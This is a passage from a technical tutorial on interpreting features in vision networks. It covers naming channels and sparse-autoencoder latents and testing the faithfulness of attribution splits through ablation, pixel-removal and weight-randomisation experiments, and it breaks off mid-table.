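Latents, channels and subspaces are identified only by number, even when a latent reappears in several training runs. A component map narrows down where to look, but to find out what a feature detects there, researchers compare many images that affect it, or change the feature and look at the result.

### Images made to excite a channel

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* replaces each channel's number with a picture, made by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to increase the channel's activation. The article pairs these pictures with attribution, multiplying each channel's activation by the target's gradient. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a reader sees pictures of a floppy ear, a snout or fur next to each channel's contribution to the class. Pointing at a picture shows a heatmap of where the channel fired, and clicking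 on it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed to it and those in higher layers that it supported.

The article uses synthesised images to avoid spurious correlations. Floppy ears nearly always appear in photographs with the rest of a dog, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a channel detects. A synthesised image is optimised to activate the channel, so it contains mainly what the channel responds to. However, unrestricted optimisation tends to produce unrecognisable patterns that still activate the channel, and the constraints that prevent this also affect how the image looks. A single image also works badly for a channel that responds to two unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

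People also seem to learn more from photographs. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which participants predicted which of two images would strongly activate a neuron. Real photographs helped them more than synthesised pictures did. In a later experiment, participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a neuron's activation, and synthesised pictures had little advantage over photographs.

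### Examples in which the feature mattered

The usual way to choose photographs is to rank a dataset by how strongly each image activates the feature and look at the top few. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this can give the wrong impression of how a network uses the feature. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, ranks the images by the feature's relevance to a prediction. For a channel with activation $z_i$ and relevance $R_i$ at position $i$, the two rankings use

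$$\sum_i z_i(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i R_i(x)$$

The rankings differ because relevance depends on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose the only route from features $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the target is a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, and the target is that neuron's output:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Target | Relevance of $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
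| Image B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Image A activates $h_1$ more strongly than image B does, but the network doesn't use $h_1$ for image A, so Relevance Maximization selects image B. In one channel of a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.111. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance across images was 0.547.

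Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation can change what a channel appears to respond to, as one channel in VGG-16 shows. The images that activated it most showed brightly coloured cars and coarse-patterned fruit and vegetables, such as bananas and artichokes. Its average relevance was highest for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the most relevant image, an alligator, the channel ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the most activating image, an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%. So the network mainly used the channel's response to coarse patterns to recognise reptiles, although bright fruit and vegetables activated it more.

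Another channel fired most strongly for thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but the images where it was most relevant mostly contained written characters. Many of these were watermarks on photographs from unrelated classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". The channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers. A good label would therefore record both that the channel detects thin white lines and that the network mostly uses it for letters.

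Achtibat and colleagues found a similar difference in the first layer of a bird classifier, where the weights can be checked. Two channels fired most strongly for green, but the most relevant images for one of them were yellow. That channel's weights favour green and suppress blue, the opposite of yellow, whereas the other channel's weights suppress red. An extremely green image can therefore excite the channel that helps to detect yellow feathers more than the feathers themselves do.

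Activation rankings also depend more than relevance rankings on how one combines the values at a channel's positions. For one VGG-16 channel, ranking images by the sum of activations gave underwater and maritime scenes, but ranking by the highest single activation gave mostly dogs' legs with long fur. Ranking by relevance gave maritime scenes either way. Across most of VGG-16's convolutional layers, the sets of images chosen by activation and by relevance overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, even when both rankings used sums.

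Because relevance depends on the target, the analyst can also collect examples for one class at a time. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all fired for buttons and keys. For photographs of remote controls, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For laptops, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel fired for both classes but had little relevance to either, and mattered most for typewriter keyboards. Labeling all four channels "buttons" would hide these differences, which the network uses to separate the classes.

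The dependence on the target is also a disadvantage, since a name based on relevant examples may not fit the feature's role in other predictions. Errors in the attribution method also affect Relevance Maximization. If the propagation rules assign too much relevance to a channel on certain images, those images will appear among its examples and make the mistaken attribution look reasonable. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of images.

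### Cropping the examples

A whole photograph contains many things besides the one the feature detects. Achtibat and colleagues remove the rest in four steps:

1. Find the position where the channel had its highest activation or relevance.
2. Crop the photograph to that position's receptive field, which is the set of pixels that can influence it.
3. Compute a conditional relevance map for the channel within the crop, and smooth it.
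4. Black out everything below a threshold, which in their examples is 40% of the map's highest value.

For one channel, the examples included a bird with a striking red spot on its head and a drill with a bright blue spark. The researchers say in a footnote that these details distracted them. Cropping and masking the images left only the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks beside the drill. Another channel's examples included a field of flowers because of some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner.

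When the map in step 3 is used to name a channel, it should usually start from that channel's activation instead of a class score, because the aim is to find what made the channel fire.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

In a convolutional network, a channel responds to pixels around the position where it is active. In a transformer, a feature's activation at one patch may depend on distant patches, so cropping around the most active patch could remove what activated it.

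Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose Causal Feature Explanation to deal with this. They take the activation of an SAE latent as the target and attribute it to the image's patches, by default with the AttnLRP rules. For latent $k$ with activation $z_k$ on image $I$, the result is a score for every patch $p$:

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

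Here $A$ is the attribution, and ERF stands for effective receptive field, which indicates the parts of the image that influenced a unit. An ordinary receptive field contains every pixel that could influence the unit, which in a transformer is usually the whole image.

These maps can lead researchers to label a feature differently. One latent might be labelled "open mouth" based only on where it fires, but Han and colleagues call it "roaring face" because its effective receptive field also includes the eyes and nose. The "despair" latent, traced earlier to spilled pills, also required a frowning face. A third latent fired at seemingly arbitrary places, but it appears to represent the number three, because the maps marked three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in another.

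Such cases are a minority. Han and colleagues inspected 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP image encoder and counted those that fired away from their evidence. They found very few before layer 9, all of them latents of the class token, and the proportion peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that the count is subjective, but it suggests that where a latent fires is often a fair guide to what it responds to, except in late layers and for the class token.

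The main quantitative evidence comes from the earlier insertion test, which adds patches to a blank image. AttnLRP did better on it than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Ranking patches by attribution instead of activation helped a little even for latents that activate in the same place as the image content that triggers them.

The word "causal" in the method's name is too strong for what this test can establish. Kim and the same two colleagues later renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and described insertion as a proxy for sufficiency, meaning that the inserted patches are enough to restore the activation. The claim that "roaring face" needs the eyes and nose is about necessity. Covering only the eyes and measuring the drop in activation would test it more directly.

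Kim and colleagues also extend the map to other kinds of features and networks. Their instance-specific effective receptive field attributes whatever a network has computed at one position, such as a latent's activation or the whole vector of channel activations, to the pixels of one image. The attribution method can vary with the network. For convolutional networks, they split the activation vector $v_j$ at a position into the contributions $\hat v_i$ from positions in the layer below, and give each one the share

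$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}$$

If two lower positions contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ to the vector $(4, 2)$, their shares are $12/20 = 0.6$ and $8/20 = 0.4$. The receptive field of the upper position is then 0.6 times that of the first lower position plus 0.4 times that of the second. Repeating this for each layer leads back to the pixels.

To collect examples of a layer's concepts, Kim and colleagues sampled one position from each of 50,000 images, favoring positions that contributed more to the output. As in Relevance Maximization, this kept sky and grass from filling the collection merely because they are common.

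### Changing a feature and looking at the result

Even a perfect map can't distinguish two features that respond to the same pixels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of SAE latents that fired on nearly the same images and regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. Texture and colour are also hard to tell apart when they occur together. To separate such latents, Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened one of them and turned the changed activations back into an image.

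If latent $i$ has the activation $f_i(x)$ and the direction $v_i$, their method, RecSAEI, replaces a patch's activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. In the earlier example, where latent 2 contributed $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the activation $(3, 1)$, setting $\gamma = 3$ gives $(4, 2)$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives $(2.5, 0.5)$. The edit leaves the SAE's error term in place, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. Gu and colleagues edit only the patches that hold most of the latent's activation, run the rest of the image encoder, and pass the output to a separate decoder trained to reconstruct images from patch tokens.

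One latent activated on birds with pale tails, but these examples were also consistent with it responding to a tail pose, a prominent tail or a bird in flight. When the researchers strengthened the latent, the tail became brighter and whiter, which suggested that the latent responds to white tail feathers.

To measure whether such pictures help, they gave different kinds of evidence about a latent to a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model then had to choose which of two similar new photographs activated the latent more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each test used 1,000 latents with five pairs of photographs each, after the researchers had excluded latents that fired too often or too much on backgrounds. These are the percentages of correct choices for latents of the vision transformer DINOv3:

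| Evidence about the latent | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| High activation and edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| High activation, low activation and edited images | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding edited images to the examples with high and low activation improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. Adding low-activation images to high-activation ones helped more, by up to 6.9 points, and needs no decoder. Edited images are therefore most useful when ordinary examples fit two specific explanations of what a feature responds to.

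The edited images can also be misleading. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder, the latent's activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the others, the visible change did not reliably show what the latent responds to, so this check is worth running before using an edited image to name a feature.

Class-token latents need an extra step because the decoder only accepts patches. Gu and colleagues use gradients to find patch latents that are active in the image and affect the class-token latent. They then combine the directions of these patch latents and use the result to edit the patches. These edits moved the class-token latent in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

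### Whether people can recognise the pattern

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. Colin and colleagues tested this by comparing individual neurons with directions from matrix factorisation. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and collected 16,835 responses. Between 129 and 133 participants successfully completed each experiment.

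In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature on the right of the screen and nine contrasting images on the left. Between them were two new images, and the participant had to choose the one that shared a pattern with the images on the right. Each person saw 40 trials with either neurons or learned directions, but not both. To make the comparison fair, the researchers took 80 neurons per network and matched each to a direction:

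1. Collect the 300 images that most strongly activate the neuron.
2. Factorise the layer's activations on those images into 10 directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

The matched directions were at least as important to the class scores as the neurons, according to their gradients.

The experiment had a confound that also affected earlier studies. If the contrasting images all show monkeys, a participant can pick the image without a monkey and never notice what the strongly activating images have in common. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

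| Experiment | Network | Contrasts matched by category | Neurons, % correct | Learned directions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did better with the learned directions in all three experiments. On ResNet50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points after the control, so the confound doesn't explain the advantage. However, the researchers looked through the trials and found that the matching had only partly worked. In both networks, the learned directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, but the neurons showed no significant trend.

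The choice of features also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when the features were neurons, but ResNet50 did better when they were learned directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's. Judging ResNet50 by its neurons alone would underestimate how recognisable its features are.

This is good evidence for using learned directions, but it may not apply to every kind. Colin and colleagues used matrix factorisation around one neuron at a time, not SAEs or directions learned from a whole layer. The task also measures whether people can match a pattern, not whether they can name it correctly. For example, someone could match images of pale-tailed birds in flight while wrongly believing the feature detects flight.

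### A procedure for naming features

Taken together, these studies suggest a procedure for naming a feature that has a large share of the score:

1. Collect the images where the feature was most relevant to the target and those where it was most active. Add some with moderate and low activation, preferably from the same categories.
2. Map what made the feature fire in each image. In a convolutional network, crop the image first. In a transformer, keep the whole image, because the evidence may be far from the active patch.
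3. Write down the most likely name and its main rivals, such as "white tail", "raised tail" and "bird in flight".
4. Look for images that separate the rivals, such as a white-tailed bird on the ground. If there are none, edit the feature and check that re-encoding the edited image changes its activation as intended.
5. Give only the name to someone who has not seen the examples. Show them 20 pairs of new, similar images and ask which one activates the feature more. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time.
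6. Record the name together with its score on this test, the example images, the layer and the target. If the examples form two unrelated groups, record both.
7. If no name passes, write "no name fits" and keep the feature's number, images and share.

Descriptions of some features will fail because there is no word for what the feature responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which is easy to recognise but has no common name. A description can also lose detail even when suitable words exist. In a test by Gu and colleagues on 200 latents from bird photographs, GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly 72.9% of the time when given all three kinds of images, but 67.1% when given a sentence written from the same images.

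An unnamed feature should therefore stay in the table with its pictures, because removing it would leave part of the score unaccounted for.

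## Testing whether the split is faithful

A split is faithful if its shares and maps describe what the network did with the image. A feature can have an accurate name and still be assigned the wrong share of the score. Researchers test faithfulness by checking the arithmetic, switching features off, removing parts of the image, watching the network's internal activity and randomising its weights. A wrong split can pass any one of these tests.

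### Checking the sums

The test that takes the least compute checks two sums and needs no further runs of the network. At each pixel, the component maps should add up to the ordinary map, and the shares should add up to the target or to its difference from the baseline. If either sum is off, the split has left something out, such as relevance that went to biases or an SAE's error term.

Expressing the gap as a percentage of the total being explained can be misleading, because the same error looks larger when the total is small. Mazur and colleagues measured it this way in their graphs for image generators, and the median for image features was 6.5% in one model and 42.6% in another. Most of the difference arose because the second model's totals were much smaller. Dividing by the sum of the absolute shares avoids this problem. For example, if two shares are 102 and −101, their total is 1,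 so an error of 1 is 100% of the total but about 0.5% of the sum of the absolute shares.

A perfect sum is also compatible with a completely wrong split. The small three-pixel network from the first section has the ordinary map $(2, 0, -1)$. Someone who knew nothing about its two features could give each of them half of that map:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct split, feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
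| Correct split, feature 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Invented split, feature 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented split, feature 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both splits add up exactly, but the invented one credits feature 2 with pixel 1, though the two aren't connected, and treats the feature as raising the output when it lowers it. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with completeness pass a sum test trivially. The test is good at catching software bugs, but it can't show that a method divides the score correctly.

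Even a split that follows the network's own arithmetic may not predict the effect of changing one part of the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models, which are language models that score a chatbot's answers. The score is a weighted sum of the final hidden vector, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to that vector, so the score divides exactly among the layers. Nadaf then swapped each layer's activations between a better and a worse answer and measured the change in the score. The rank correlation between each layer's share of the score and this change averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

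These averages come from only one pair of answers per quality dimension, so the exact values mean little. The disagreement is unsurprising, because a layer can add little to the final vector directly and still supply information that later layers need. The split attributes the effect of that information to the later layers.

### Switching features off

Ablation tests whether the shares match what the network does without a feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters (channels) with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded how far the top class's logit fell. They repeated the process with the three simpler scores:

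| Score | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Conductance came second to gradient × activation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours gradient × activation. Switching off one filter while the others stay on is almost the same as computing a gradient in one large step, so the result is bound to resemble that score. They therefore use the test only to distinguish these two scores from internal influence and activation.

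Ablation is a real intervention, so a score that predicts its result is useful. Gradient × activation is the better choice here for predicting what would happen without one particular filter. The argument from Dhamdhere and colleagues works only if each filter's score is supposed to be its share of a total, and ablating a single filter doesn't measure that share.

The two scores also measure the effects of different changes. Gradient × activation estimates the effect of setting one filter's activation to zero, which is what the ablation does. Conductance measures a filter's contribution as the image changes from black to the photograph, when all the filters change together.

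*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compares gradient-based estimates of ablation effects with measured ones in a model of the fruit fly's visual system that has 604 groups of connections between cell types. Dhawan removed each group in turn by replacing its signal with its average over other movies. The rank correlation was 0.126 when the estimate assumed replacement by zero, and 0.872 when it assumed the same average as the experiment. Both versions still separated important connections from unimportant ones well, scoring 0.933 and 0.970 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A poor correlation may therefore mean only that the attribution and the ablation used different reference values.

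The choice of replacement value also matters. Dhawan avoided replacing a signal with its average over the movie the model was processing, because that average still contains information about the movie.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove, in order of conductance, before the network changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, with only three of the 100 photographs requiring more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs, so removing ten filters is not usually enough by itself to change a prediction. This is good evidence that conductance finds filters the prediction depends on, but it doesn't show that filters with low conductance are unimportant, since the experiment never removed those on their own.

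Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, applied a similar test to networks that outline or detect objects. They removed channels cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how fast the output fell. Higher scores mean a faster fall:

| Ranking of channels | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
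|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Relevance, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Ranking channels by activation came last on all four networks, but no other ranking was best on all of them. The test measures only whether the order is useful, so it can't confirm that a channel with a share of 6 contributed twice as much as one with a share of 3.

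Ablation has to take place in the original network. Mazur and colleagues trace their graphs in a simplified copy of an image generator, where any ablation would agree with the graph by construction. In the original, the predicted influence of one feature on another had an average rank correlation with the measured effect of 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in graphs for text features. The text graphs were worse at ranking the effects of ablation even though features accounted for 84% of the total in them, compared with 46% in the image graphs.

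### Features that work together

Suppose a later unit computes $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, and both features have activation 1 on the photograph and 0 on the black image. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 if either is missing, like a logical "and". The function $y = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ works like an "or", since either feature alone gives an output of 1.

| | Conductance of each feature | Gradient × activation of each | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing both |
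|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Or" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient × activation correctly predicts the effect of removing one feature in both cases, but its shares add up to 2 for the "and" and 0 for the "or". Conductance correctly predicts the effect of removing both features, but not the effect of removing only one.

Conductance can also fail for larger groups. If a network adds the outputs of two separate "and" units, the output is 2 and each of the four features has a share of 0.5. Removing both features of one "and" lowers the output by 1, as their shares predict, but removing one feature from each "and" lowers it by 2, although those shares also add up to 1. No list with one number per feature could correctly predict the drop in all of these cases.

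Shrikumar and colleagues measured this kind of error on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those for a black image and reset them all to their black-image values. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' shares. Resetting the whole layer would have matched the sum of all the shares, because the method is complete, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a subset. The average errors were:

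| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance did no better than a single gradient, even though this test used the same baseline as the attribution. DeepLIFT had the smallest errors and took about 15 seconds, far less than conductance. Its default settings include a rule designed for some cases where Integrated Gradients fails, and without that rule its errors were close to those of the other methods. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that gradient × change in activation may do much worse where the output has levelled off.

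Testing every group of features is impossible in practice, since even 20 features form more than a million groups. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) notes that finding groups of important neurons by ablating all combinations is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Testing all pairs among the ten features with the largest shares, however, takes only 45 runs. If the effect of removing a pair is very different from the sum of the effects of removing each feature separately, the explanation should report the pair together.

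### When attribution methods agree with each other

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement with an experiment. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise positive film reviews from the SAE latents of GPT-2 Small. They attributed the classifier's output to 116 latents using three methods: Integrated Gradients, a form of Gradient × Input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The methods' rankings of the latents correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80.

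The researchers then increased each latent and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The correlation between the attributions and the size of this change was only 0.20 to 0.28, and no method significantly predicted its direction. However, a fair test must measure changes in the same output that the attributions explain, and here the attributions explained the added classifier while the experiment measured the language model. The classifier may rely on latents that the model doesn't use to choose between those two words, so the low correlations don't prove that the attributions were wrong about the classifier.

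Inactive latents can also make a method look better than it is. Removing a latent that is already at zero has no effect, so a method can do better on the test just by ranking such latents last. In a separate ablation test with a linear classifier, attributions for individual sentences correlated at 0.414 with effect size, against −0.269 for attributions averaged over many sentences. This advantage disappeared when Xie and Al-Moubayed counted only active latents, with correlations of 0.202 for individual sentences and 0.285 for the averages.

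### Removing parts of the image

Ablating a feature tests how it affects the output, but not how the pixels affect the feature. That requires a separate test, such as removing the pixels that the feature's component map marks and checking whether the feature responds less.

Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test on backgrounds. For each channel, they calculated how much of its component map's positive relevance lay outside the detected object. They then disturbed the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much the channel's relevance changed. The two quantities correlated at 0.55 to 0.80 across the four networks. Maps of where the channel was active had somewhat lower correlations, of 0.50 to 0.71, but greatly overestimated the background's role. Their typical error was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for the component maps. Both quantities are calculated from relevance, so the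 test can't detect errors in the relevance scores themselves.

One example tests both removing an object from the image and switching off channels. Channels for dog features were relevant when YOLOv6 detected a frisbee. Painting the dog out of the photograph made the network miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's logit by about 6% in photographs with a dog but had no significant effect in those without one, which rules out that the channels support frisbee detection in general.

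Removing pixels creates a new difficulty, because the network may react to the hole. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in order of importance in four ways. Three filled the patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the scan's own lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patches at all. These are the areas under the confidence curve, where lower is better:

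| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. The black value lies outside the range of the test scans and probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. With attention masking, the better maps clearly outperformed a random order. The loss of this difference with black patches is a stronger finding than the change in ranking between types of removal, which Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap throughout. The study covers one task and one network, whose accuracy was 57%.

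The choice of target also affects the score. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Comparing a component map for one class with a map of whatever activated the feature would be unfair because the two maps have different targets.

Removing pixels (deletion) and restoring them (insertion) can also lead to opposite conclusions. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested standard methods on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.039, where lower is better) but the worst insertion score (0.098, where higher is better). Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency, so reporting only one can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

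### Tests with a known answer

Some experiments test attributions without removing parts of the image, by using a setup in which the parts that can affect each output are known in advance. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classifier output, which had no connection to the other three photographs. Any attribution for an output that falls outside its own photograph must therefore be wrong.

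One test puts two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the input, but only one of them can affect the score. Grad-CAM marked both because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions, and its channel maps have the same fault. Integrated Gradients made almost no such errors, because the gradient is zero wherever the input is not connected to the score. Passing this test shows that a method ignores pixels that cannot affect the score, but not that it divides the credit correctly within the right photograph.

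Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a comparable test on text. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They checked whether the attributions for the edited sentence ranked the latents that had changed above the others. The score was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. After a deletion, many of the changed latents are probably inactive, which leaves little to attribute. Using the original sentence as the baseline would reveal them, but it would make the test circular, because the attributions would then be proportional to the changes in activation.

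### Reaching the same output by another route

A map can pass an insertion test even when the network uses different features from those it used on the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. To produce it, they optimised a map for the insertion score with no other constraint. On VGG16 the map scored 0.729, above Grad-CAM's 0.453, but it consisted of scattered fragments.

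They test for rerouting in three steps:

1. On the original photograph, switch off channels near the end of the network one by one, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the class's probability most. Stop when the probability has fallen to half.
2. Run the insertion test with all channels on, which gives the score $A$.
3. Run it again with the chosen channels off, which gives the score $A_{-S}$.

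The measure is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

If removing the channels that supported the original prediction lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2, 40% of the score remains and $\rho$ is 0.4. A high $\rho$ means that the network uses other channels to score the class in the partial images.

On ImageNet photographs, the optimised map had a $\rho$ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. The other methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.357 to 0.424 on VGG16 and from 0.382 to 0.458 on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left the scores almost unchanged, with $\rho$ around 0.995, so the fall in $\rho$ depends on which channels are switched off.

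A second check starts from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. Zhang and McMillan optimised a map on this image for every class except the one the network already predicted. The map can blend the black with a different fill value, which was enough to draw patterns the network recognised. Across five convolutional networks, the unconstrained method produced the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases. When they blocked every optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph, the rate fell to 0.1% or less.

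Neither check is sufficient alone. A looser version of the constraint had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of cases. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked patches instead of channels, $\rho$ didn't distinguish the unconstrained map (0.453) from AttnLRP (0.467). There is also no agreed value of $\rho$ above which a map fails.

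The ratio tests a ranking of pixels and does not directly test feature shares. With a split, an analyst can make a more detailed comparison by keeping only the pixels that the map ranks highest, computing the shares again and comparing them with those for the full photograph. If the score has recovered but the leading features are different, the network has reached that score in a different way.

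### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test. The experimenter replaces the weights with random values in all layers at once, cumulatively from the output layer downwards, or in one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. The new maps should differ from the originals. In a related test, the experimenter retrains the network on shuffled labels, which takes much more computation.

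Several popular methods did badly on this test. Guided backpropagation has a poor record because it failed, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists its combination with Grad-CAM among the failures too. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the original study fully passed. For some of the others, the maps looked very much alike but differed on numerical measures of similarity, so it helps to compare maps both by eye and numerically.

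A failure can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps marked the right object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. With a single object on a plain background, a map from any network may follow the object's outline, since there is little else to mark. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so a program that accidentally swapped the shares of two features would also pass.

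A split needs separate tests for the layers above and below the chosen features. Randomising the layers above changes how the output uses the features, so the features' shares of the attribution should change. The component maps may still look the same, because in Grad-CAM this randomisation can change only the scale and sign of a channel's map. Randomising the layers below should change the component maps, but it also changes what channel 10 detects, so the channel's old name no longer applies.

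The following table lists common symptoms of a faulty split, with likely causes and remedies:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Component maps don't add up to the ordinary map | A missing error term or shortcut, a ReLU on each map, or different paths for the two steps | Add the missing part, keep the signs, or use conductance |
| Maps add up, but the total misses the target | Biases absorbed part of the score, or the path had too few steps | Report the absorbed part, or double the steps |
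| Sums are exact, but single ablations disagree | Different targets or reference values, or features that interact | Match the target and reference value, then test pairs |
| Removing any one feature does nothing, but removing several does | Features that can replace each other | Report them as a group |
| Deleting marked patches is no better than deleting random ones | The fill disrupts the network, or the map is wrong | Try a natural fill or attention masking before rejecting the map |
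| Insertion score is high, but different features carry the score | Pathway rerouting | Reject the map as an account of the original prediction |
| Maps stay the same after randomising all layers | The method mostly traces the image, or the image contains only one object | Test images with several objects, then change the method or its rules |
| Component maps of different features look alike | The propagation rules erase differences, or the features occupy the same pixels | Try another rule, then edit one feature at a time |

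## What the split adds to a single saliency map, and what it costs

Even a faithful split is wasted effort if a reader would reach the same conclusion from one heatmap. People use heatmaps mainly to learn why a network made a decision and to catch it relying on something it shouldn't. An experiment has directly compared the two kinds of explanation for the first use.

### Telling what the network used

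Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs, and one of them learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and needed no knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of explanation. Four groups saw a single heatmap, made with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM or relevance propagation. The fifth saw CRP's component maps with example images chosen by Relevance Maximization.

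| Explanation | Said yes when the border mattered | Said no when it didn't | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
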